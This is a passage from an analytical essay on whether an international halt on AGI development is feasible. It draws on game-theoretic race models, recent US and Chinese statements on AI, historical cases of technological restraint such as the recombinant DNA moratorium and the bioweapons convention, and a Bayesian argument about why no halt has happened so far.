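where *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
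| Winner takes all, less predictable race (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, fairly predictable race (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Under the first set of assumptions, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause without any promise from the other. A state that thinks extinction is at least ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause alone, which never happens in the simpler game.

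The difference comes from how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, it wins safely. In a fairly predictable race between equals, a pausing state beats a racing one about 18% of the time. When both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. Roussel and colleagues say σ covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

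The model makes a moratorium look much easier than it would be, because its states in effect get the safety that a release condition is supposed to secure and give up only some speed. A real halt might last for decades without anyone learning how to build superintelligence safely, and the states would go without its benefits all that time. The model is therefore better evidence for careful development than for a ban.

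The 15% is also a guess, though a reasonable one. In the surveys it draws on, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The paper lists other simplifications, including that the states choose only once, that they agree about the cost, and that each acts as a single person would, although an American president also has to consider elections. More competitors would probably make a stable pause less likely.

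Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same year. The polls are useful evidence about public opinion, but the order is poor evidence of a trend because Trump cancelled it when he returned to office (The Indian Express, *‘A sick conspiracy’*, 2026).

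### When the finish is near

States make decisions about AI repeatedly, which can help them cooperate because each can punish the other later. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose in every round between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects the risks. AGI may arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does.

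If AGI probably won't arrive soon, the ordinary profits from careful development matter more and cooperation is easier to sustain. If it could arrive in the next round, a country might break the agreement, win the race, and never face punishment. This suggests that governments should negotiate early, even though that is when they have the least evidence that they need to.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. Root finds that the two countries would sabotage each other, and that repeated play makes their rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that build up over time. The models differ greatly in detail, but in each of them restraint is worthwhile because of a shared danger.

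### What could still break a halt

Even if both governments believed the danger was large, a halt could fail because one of them ran a secret project. In the 60% case, a state can tolerate a 38% chance that its rival is cheating, so inspections don't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman add that other countries can see very large data centres from outside, and that inspectors could also monitor chips. They concede that better training methods could make cheating harder to detect.

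Speed of detection matters even more in the 30% case. A state that breaks the halt gets 70 only if its rival doesn't start racing too. If the rival notices quickly and joins the race, both get 42, less than under the halt. A state that could win before anyone noticed would still be tempted to race.

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections revealing enough to reassure a rival often reveal military secrets too. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, as is the case with AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different because so few projects could build it. Their argument works for enormous training runs, but less well for research, where military and civilian uses are still hard to tell apart.

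Disagreement about *p* is probably a harder problem than secrecy. If one state puts the risk at 60% and the other at 5%, the sceptic expects 57 from a mutual race and 50 from a mutual halt, so it prefers to race. The worried state can predict this, and because halting alone would only make its position worse, it races too, expecting 24. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because neither state cheated. The more sceptical government in effect decides for both, unless the worried one can persuade it to change its mind.

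Unequal starting positions cause a different difficulty. In the first case in the table from Roussel and colleagues, suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. The laggard would then join a pause only if *C* is above 3.7, compared with 1.6 for equal states. The frontrunner is much more willing to pause, because it expects to win anyway. But a laggard has little to lose by taking risks, and a halt would make its second place permanent, so it might want something in return for pausing, such as a share of the benefits or access to chips.

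A halt may bind only the careful, as More and Merkle complained in 2000. Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours racing. An American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

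Much depends on that "if". If loss of control accounts for only a quarter of the 20%, building would avoid a 15% risk of Chinese domination but double the risk of extinction, from 5% to 10%. Some people would accept that exchange, but they should recognise that it makes extinction more likely. The example also assumes that racing does not make the careful government less careful. If haste raised its risk from 10% to 25%, halting would be safer even on the original terms.

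### Companies have a government

OpenAI and Anthropic are also racing each other, but the same government can regulate both. Suppose the two players in the 30% case are American companies. A fine of more than 28 for racing would make halting the better choice for each, whatever the other did. If regulators caught only four violators in five, the fine would have to be above 35. No higher authority could fine the United States or China, so any agreement between them has to be worth keeping for its own sake, or because each can punish the other.

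Altman made this distinction in September. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he said that competitive pressure among Americans should never justify recklessness, and that the companies would need their government's help for international coordination. International coordination does need governments, but restraining competition among American companies may need one too. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Liability slightly strengthens the incentive to slow down, but a company that does so still can't stop its rivals from carrying on.

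House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us," as he said in an interview quoted by WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). American law could end the race between American companies but not the race between states. How much that matters depends partly on how far Chinese progress relies on American models. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, which China called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, as the AI Futures Project argues, but it would not stop China altogether.

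The RAND model assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American companies asked for a slower pace, but the US president refused.

### What Washington says

President Trump has given two different reasons for refusing. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Someone who believes this puts *p* near zero and would want to race even if China offered to stop, so they don't need the race objection. But the day before, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in November he made the race objection explicitly, saying "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

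He made that remark in a television interview reported in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In the same interview, he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind, so there may be some room for regulation at home. His claim that China had no guardrails was wrong, or at least badly exaggerated, since the Chinese authorities had published the third version of their AI safety framework in September.

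Trump has been more consistent about international limits. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" to manage, but that he opposed anything to "control and stifle" it. Reports differ on whether he rejected "globalist" regulation, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him, or "robust" regulation, as in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*. Rejecting "globalist" regulation would leave much more room for American law.

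### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have managed a few narrow agreements. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans wanted to discuss risks and the Chinese wanted an end to chip restrictions, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026). That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could seek an agreement because its companies were winning. This matches how a frontrunner behaves in the moratorium model, although Trump has since shown no interest in a pause.

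At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). One likely use would be to warn the other country when an AI agent breaks into its computers. The technology analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents.

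Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still build some of the trust that an assurance game requires, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could build that trust. He also thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

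### What Beijing says

In its published position, China takes the danger more seriously than Trump does. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 15 September that China gives equal weight to development and security, and called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. In 2025, Xi had already proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation while the United States was rejecting international regulation, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

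Even so, China does not want to slow down. When reporters asked Guo about the American executives' proposal, he complained about fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI and does not speak for the government, but his view fits what Guo had said.

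A state's statements in favor of human control are weak evidence that it would honor a halt, because a state that meant to cheat would make them too. China's refusal to slow down is more informative, but China was not refusing a mutual halt. Amodei had combined his call for pacing with support for keeping advanced chips from China. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the state-backed Global Times read his essay as an attempt to hold China back, and a government that is behind in AI could reasonably see it that way. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have offered the other a halt on equal terms, so nobody knows how either would respond.

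## What do earlier cases of technological restraint show?

People on both sides of the debate cite how societies have treated other technologies. McKibben gave examples of restraint ranging from Chinese seafaring to genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that this restraint had ended, covered only some countries or relied on substitutes.

These answers are all true, but they use different tests of success. Japan's rejection of firearms is a failure only if restraint has to last forever. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the shoguns kept their ban for 250 years. Most people who want to halt AGI would welcome a halt that long. A better objection is that Japan was largely closed to foreigners for most of that time, so it had little reason to fear rivals with guns. It rearmed quickly once American warships arrived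 in the 1850s.

The modified crops show that restraint in one region does not bind another, which is a serious problem if a single developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe. CFCs are McKibben's strongest example because nearly every country agreed to stop making them and the agreement has largely held. But manufacturers had replacements to sell, and the ozone layer can withstand a few violations.

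### Longer lists

Grace thought it was historically false that technology is unstoppable. In her 2022 essay, she listed about ten kinds of valuable technology that she guessed people had drastically slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and human cloning. She cited vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. She also estimated that privacy and ethics rules accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran herself.

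She also argued that the economic incentive to develop a valuable invention is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. This is good evidence against technological inevitability in general, but weaker evidence about AI, because several of the world's richest companies are already making a serious attempt to develop it.

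Most of Grace's examples also involve a government restraining people who live under its laws. A drug company that ignored American regulators would lose its business, but no regulator can do that to China. Grace replies that people often coordinate without a treaty. For example, hardly anyone eats sand, because nearly everyone can see it would be a mistake. This kind of coordination would work for AGI if every government capable of building it came to think that doing so was suicidal, but they don't think so now.

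Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts then examined a few cases more closely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. By 2023 Jeffrey Heninger had studied three. The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

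| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protest that grew into national movements, and reactor accidents |
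| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

These sums are large enough to show that valuable technologies are not always pursued. However, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it is unclear who could have collected the money. Cooling the planet would benefit everyone, but a company that paid for it couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they probably have a stronger incentive to proceed.

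The geoengineering case also shows that a taboo can be fragile. Climate scientists barely published on the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts points out that even regulation as successful as that of nuclear power might not be enough for AI. The danger from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

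### Maas's paths untaken

In the widest search, Maas collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and tried to work out why. He used his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to AGI, and he says many cases need much more checking.

Some earlier cases of restraint are impressive. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. They did so after an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed, according to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, the version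 of Maas's essay he posted for effective altruists.

Other cases hardly count as restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine, but weak batteries may have mattered more. Maas himself says that the restraint reflected real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

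Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than they are, but that AI lacks several features that made it easier in the past. Some abandoned projects needed long, uncertain development and would have earned nothing until they were finished. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, while an AI company can sell every intermediate model. Often a single institution also controlled the whole project and could end it with one decision. When he published the essay, Maas did not yet think that restraint was the right strategy for AI.

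Long lists of cases can show that restraint happens, but studying a few cases closely is more useful for learning when it works. Four cases are often discussed or should be.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped. Others carried on, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the dangers, and its president asked Berg for help.

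On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated", and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research.

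Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and decided by a majority to resume the research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. The riskiest experiments required airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

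The letter calling for a pause in recombinant DNA research had asked for a delay until scientists either understood the hazards better or had adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and Singer (1995) acknowledge in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists still had very little evidence about the hazards at Asilomar. They could restart because they had ways to contain the bacteria, including weakening them. Lifting a halt to AGI on similar terms would require an equivalent safeguard, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to weaken a superintelligence and keep it useful.

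The feared diseases never appeared. Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules until most such work was unregulated. A critic can therefore call the moratorium a false alarm, but the seven-month delay was a small setback, and the scientists could not have known in 1974 that they didn't need it. Some scientists disliked the caution from the start. At an earlier, smaller meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that researchers trying to control cancer should "accept some risk", as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

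Berg doubted that the method would work everywhere. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he explained that the researchers had raised the alarm about their own work and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. He expected a similar conference to fail on questions that involved economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict, and AI involves plenty of both. AI researchers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but they did so after their employers had become some of the most valuable companies in the world.

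### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, and Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. The treaty took effect in March 1975.

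The Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent Joy liked best, and it appears to have worked well. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report that it has 188 member states and that there is no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They attribute its lack of inspections partly to the difficulty of recognising a weapons programme.

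The Soviet Union took advantage of that. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how its government decided to build a large new programme at about the time Nixon stopped the American one. The Soviet Union broke the convention for nearly two decades. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran this work, was set up in April 1974, the same month in which Berg gathered his colleagues to draft their letter. It used recombinant DNA to try to make germs more useful to an army, Zilinskas writes. The usual description of Berg's moratorium as "universally observed" can therefore apply only to people whose work other scientists could see.

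Western governments had some clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But outsiders did not learn how large the programme was until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The Soviet case shows that a country may not follow its rival's example of restraint. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, concluded that officials had expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The case also suggests that the lack of inspections hurt both sides. Inspections in America might have reassured Soviet officials, provided they were willing to trust the inspectors.

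Yet the cheating did not give the Soviet Union control of the world, or even a clear advantage. The United States still had nuclear weapons, which protected it even though it had been deceived. A country that honoured a halt to AGI while its rival secretly built a superintelligence might have nothing comparable to protect it.

### Human cloning and germline editing

Germline editing changes genes in an egg, sperm or embryo, so the person's descendants inherit the change. Like human cloning, it remains very rare. Grace finds this notable because the countries involved largely held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

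In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many of their colleagues thought nobody should attempt germline editing without proof that it was useful and completely safe. When CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made germline editing practical, biologists responded much as they had in the 1970s. *Trust in Science* describes informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on some uses, then a larger conference.

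Restraint on heritable human gene editing has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. He presented the work at an international conference, apparently hoping for credit, and China sent him to prison. The biological weapons treaty has never been enforced that well, and China was the state that stood to gain if Grace is right about competitiveness.

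But it is doubtful how much anyone gives up by forgoing germline editing. Berg and Singer saw technical reasons to question whether it was worth doing. Parents who carry a genetic disease can often have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A government that wanted more intelligent citizens would first have to know which genes to change, then wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, and few politicians would risk a scandal for such a distant benefit. By contrast, a company can start earning money from a new AI model on the day of its release.

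### England's machines

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could cause extremely fast economic growth. The two economists looked for earlier technologies that could have multiplied output tenfold and found very few. The closest precedent they could think of for regulating AI was England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution at home. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but workers, machines and blueprints still left the country from the 1780s to the 1840s.

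Parliament passed the first of these laws for the textile trades in 1695 and repealed the last restrictions on machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy became more self-contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. One emigrant in Jeremy's notes, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his cutlery tools around 1817. An unsigned summary of the article, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

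Many British manufacturers opposed the ban too. They lost customers, and they thought it would push other countries to work harder on their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. American chip companies say much the same about export controls today.

However, England went on building and improving steam engines and other machines, and wanted to be the only country that had them. The case is therefore evidence about how technology spreads once it exists, rather than about whether its invention can be prevented. Heninger, who did the AI Impacts case studies, thinks the distinction between invention and spread is crucial, and argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. Copying a machine is easier than inventing one because the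 copier already knows it works and has a design to follow.

A halt to AGI would require governments to prevent an innovation, if nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and also to restrict the use of existing technology. The methods behind today's best models are already widely known, and anyone who wanted to break the halt could start from them.

Erdil and Besiroglu also addressed a narrower question than whether a halt can work. They judged regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, and thought that preventing it would require restrictions to hold for decades across much of the world. They accepted that regulation could delay AI's effects, and thought governments could enforce limits on training runs beyond about 10^27 operations for some time, because such runs need so much equipment. A supporter of a five-year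 pause could therefore agree with nearly all of their argument.

### Where does AGI fit?

Four features seem to explain much of the difference between these cases. The entries for AGI are estimates, and the one in the first column is what supporters of a halt are asking for.

| Case | How long? | How large was the benefit forgone? | Could others see cheating? | Were there substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
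| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, then rules that loosened | Small, since the work soon resumed | Only if the cheats published | Other experiments |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975, with a huge secret violation | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Poorly, until scientists defected | Other weapons |
| Cloning and germline editing | Decades so far, with at least one breach | Uncertain and slow to arrive | Poorly in secret, but scientists want credit | Embryo testing, for some diseases |
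| English machinery | Well over a century on paper | Enormous for the countries without it | Poorly, with weak customs | Few |
| AGI | From a few years to for ever | Possibly enormous | Large training runs fairly well, research poorly | Narrow AI, for some purposes |

The benefit of AGI is much closer in size to that of the machines than to that of the technologies that were successfully restrained. Nobody has kept a technology with such large and obvious profits away from everyone for generations. This is the strongest historical argument against a long halt, and Grace's list does not overcome it.

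Violations of an AGI halt would be easier to detect than in most of these cases. A secret germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and customs officers in 1800 couldn't search every crate. Thousands of AI chips are harder to hide, although better algorithms will probably reduce the number a violator needs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from their own earlier work and others' that algorithmic efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a project that needed 10,000 chips would need between about 100 and 740 after five years.

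Whether AGI has a substitute depends on what people want it for. A narrower system may find a new drug, but only AGI or something close to it could replace most human labour or defeat a rival army. Doctors would therefore give up less than generals under a proposal that leaves narrow AI alone.

Supporters of a halt can choose how long it would last. A pause of a year or two, limited to the largest training runs and ending when researchers met an achievable condition, would be much like the recombinant DNA moratorium, except that more money and rival states would be involved. A permanent ban would have to last as long as the rule against human cloning and would cost far more to obey.

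The four features leave out how many violations a halt can survive, which was Yudkowsky's point about cloning in 2001. The convention on biological weapons survived an enormous violation, and He Jiankui's experiment did not endanger humanity. A halt on AGI that was observed as well as either of these restraints would still end in disaster if one unsafe superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. If early violations would produce only somewhat dangerous systems, governments would have a chance to react and restore the halt.

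### Missing cases

This evidence comes from the cases historians know about, which are not a representative sample. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that were never built get little mention in the historical record, if any. When someone does find such a case, it is tempting to assume that the technology would never have worked.

Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 80 and gave up 20. If historians know about all 80 that were built but only 5 of the 20 that were given up, they will put the rate of restraint at 6% (5 out of 85) instead of 20%.

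Collections of examples can also be biased in the other direction, making restraint look more common than it is. A rate of restraint can't be calculated from Maas's 160 candidates, because he did not count the technologies that people went ahead and built. Secret violations also make restraint look more successful than it is. A historian writing in 1988 might have listed the ban on biological weapons as a triumph of arms control, while thousands of people at Biopreparat were secretly working on the Soviet weapons program. Some of today's apparent successes could also turn out to be failures if another defector reveals a hidden program.

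Even with a complete record, people could disagree about which cases of restraint succeeded. The recombinant DNA moratorium gave scientists the time they wanted to write safety rules, but anyone who had wanted to end genetic engineering would call it a failure. The 30-year ban on strep A vaccine trials shows that regulators can hold back a valuable technology, and many people probably died because of it.

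Nuclear weapons are a rare case in which researchers have counted both the programmes that continued and those that stopped. Most of the governments that considered building a bomb gave it up, a much better result than many people expected in the 1960s, but nine countries have nuclear weapons.

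## What do decades without a halt say about whether one is feasible?

Earlier technologies are only an indirect guide to whether AGI can be halted. The proposal's own history seems a more direct guide, since people have suggested a halt since about 1990 and nobody has achieved one. A sceptic may conclude that nobody can, but the strength of that inference depends on how hard people have tried.

### Counting the attempts

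Suppose that in 1990 someone thought there was a 30% chance that a halt was feasible, in the sense that a serious effort might bring one about. If a halt is infeasible, there will certainly have been none by 2026. If it is feasible, there may still have been none, because people didn't try or because their attempts failed. Call the chance of that *f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the new estimate as

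0.3*f* / (0.3*f* + 0.7)

If people barely tried, a feasible halt might have had only a 5% chance of occurring by now. Then *f*, the chance of seeing no halt even if one is feasible, is 0.95. The estimated probability that a halt is feasible falls from 30% to about 29%, so the decades without a halt are almost no evidence against feasibility. But if people made four full attempts, each with a 30% chance of success if a halt is feasible, *f* is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the estimate falls to about 9%.

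| What people did | Chance of no halt by now, if one is feasible | New estimate that a halt is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Barely tried | 95% | 29% |
| One full attempt | 70% | 23% |
| Two full attempts | 49% | 17% |
| Four full attempts | 24% | 9% |
| Four full attempts that may share a cause of failure | 51% | 18% |

The last row covers attempts that are not independent. Perhaps a halt can succeed only once AI is good enough to frighten voters, and there is an even chance that it was never that good during the four attempts. Each attempt then had either no chance or a 60% chance of success, which still averages 30%. Four failures are weaker evidence here because all four may have happened for the same reason.

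The record looks much more like the top of the table than the bottom. A full attempt would need at least a rule about what must stop, a way to check that it had stopped, and a government seriously considering it. De Garis and Vinge doubted that a ban could work and did not campaign for one, and Joy wrote an essay. The 2023 letter had thousands of supporters but no method of verification, and few of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed expected a pause. The draft treaty of 2025 has detailed rules, but no government has adopted it. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest, but it has been in Congress for less than three months, so it is too early to call it a failure.

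A sceptic can reply that the lack of attempts is evidence against feasibility, because governments have known about the idea for years and one of them would probably have tried harder if a halt were politically possible. This argument is weak for the years before 2022, when nobody was close to building AGI and there was little to stop, but stronger for the years since. If a feasible halt had a 20% chance of happening between 2023 and 2026, its absence would lower the estimated probability that a halt is feasible from, say, 30% to about 26%. President Trump's refusal in September 2026 probably deserves some extra weight, because company leaders were asking only for a slower pace.

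Whether a halt is feasible depends on whether governments would agree to one and whether they could enforce it. The decades without a halt provide evidence almost entirely about the first question, because nobody has tried to enforce one.

Feasibility also depends on the kind of halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might gain a couple of years. A pause by the United States alone would need only one government, and a person could reasonably think it quite feasible while giving a worldwide halt lasting decades almost no chance.

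### How dismissal can fulfil itself

If everyone considers an idea hopeless, few people will work out its details, and the missing details then make it look more hopeless. Suppose an accident makes world leaders want a halt, and their chance of arranging one is 30% with a finished plan but 5% without one. If experts don't write the plan because they think a halt is impossible, the halt probably won't happen, and the experts will believe they were right. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for drafting an agreement that no government yet wants. They think negotiators will need prepared measures as soon as leaders decide to act.

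In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that MIRI's early plan to build a safe superintelligence inspired others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Dai says the plan also made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and resources. Dai adds that most of the world would not have trusted a small group to build such a machine, and that the group could not have become confident enough in the machine's safety to switch it on.

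The replies to Dai raise good objections. One commenter doubts that MIRI's plan to build an AI, as distinct from its publicity about superintelligence, did much to speed up the race. DeepMind worked on very different methods and probably did not see MIRI as a competitor. Another commenter, who spent about ten years around MIRI's researchers, remembers them as mostly trying to solve the technical problem, build up a research field and improve the judgment of people who would make the important decisions. Dai's opponents also point out that listing the plan's faults is not enough, because its supporters already thought it was bad and considered the alternatives worse, which brings the argument back to whether a halt was feasible.

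Dai gives little direct evidence that people with good plans for a pause lacked money or attention because of MIRI. Another, more innocent reason for the missing plans is that many early researchers thought AGI would depend on a clever idea and modest hardware, so they had nothing like today's chip factories to base a plan on.

The notes for an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, include the question "Is resignation itself part of the danger?" The answer depends largely on whether the states are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Pessimism does the most direct damage in an assurance game, where each state prefers to halt if its rival does but will race if it expects its rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so expecting the rival to halt would not change its choice.

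Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that even if superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners for a halt fear, their political strategy "cannot possibly work". That may be true of the existing campaigns, but a better one could still succeed.

### MIRI changes its mind

MIRI has explained in unusual detail why it changed its mind about a halt. By its own account, it began by trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to safety around 2003.

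In 2013, MIRI published a survey in which Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected giving up AGI development. MIRI's work at the time was mainly technical. It began a new research programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

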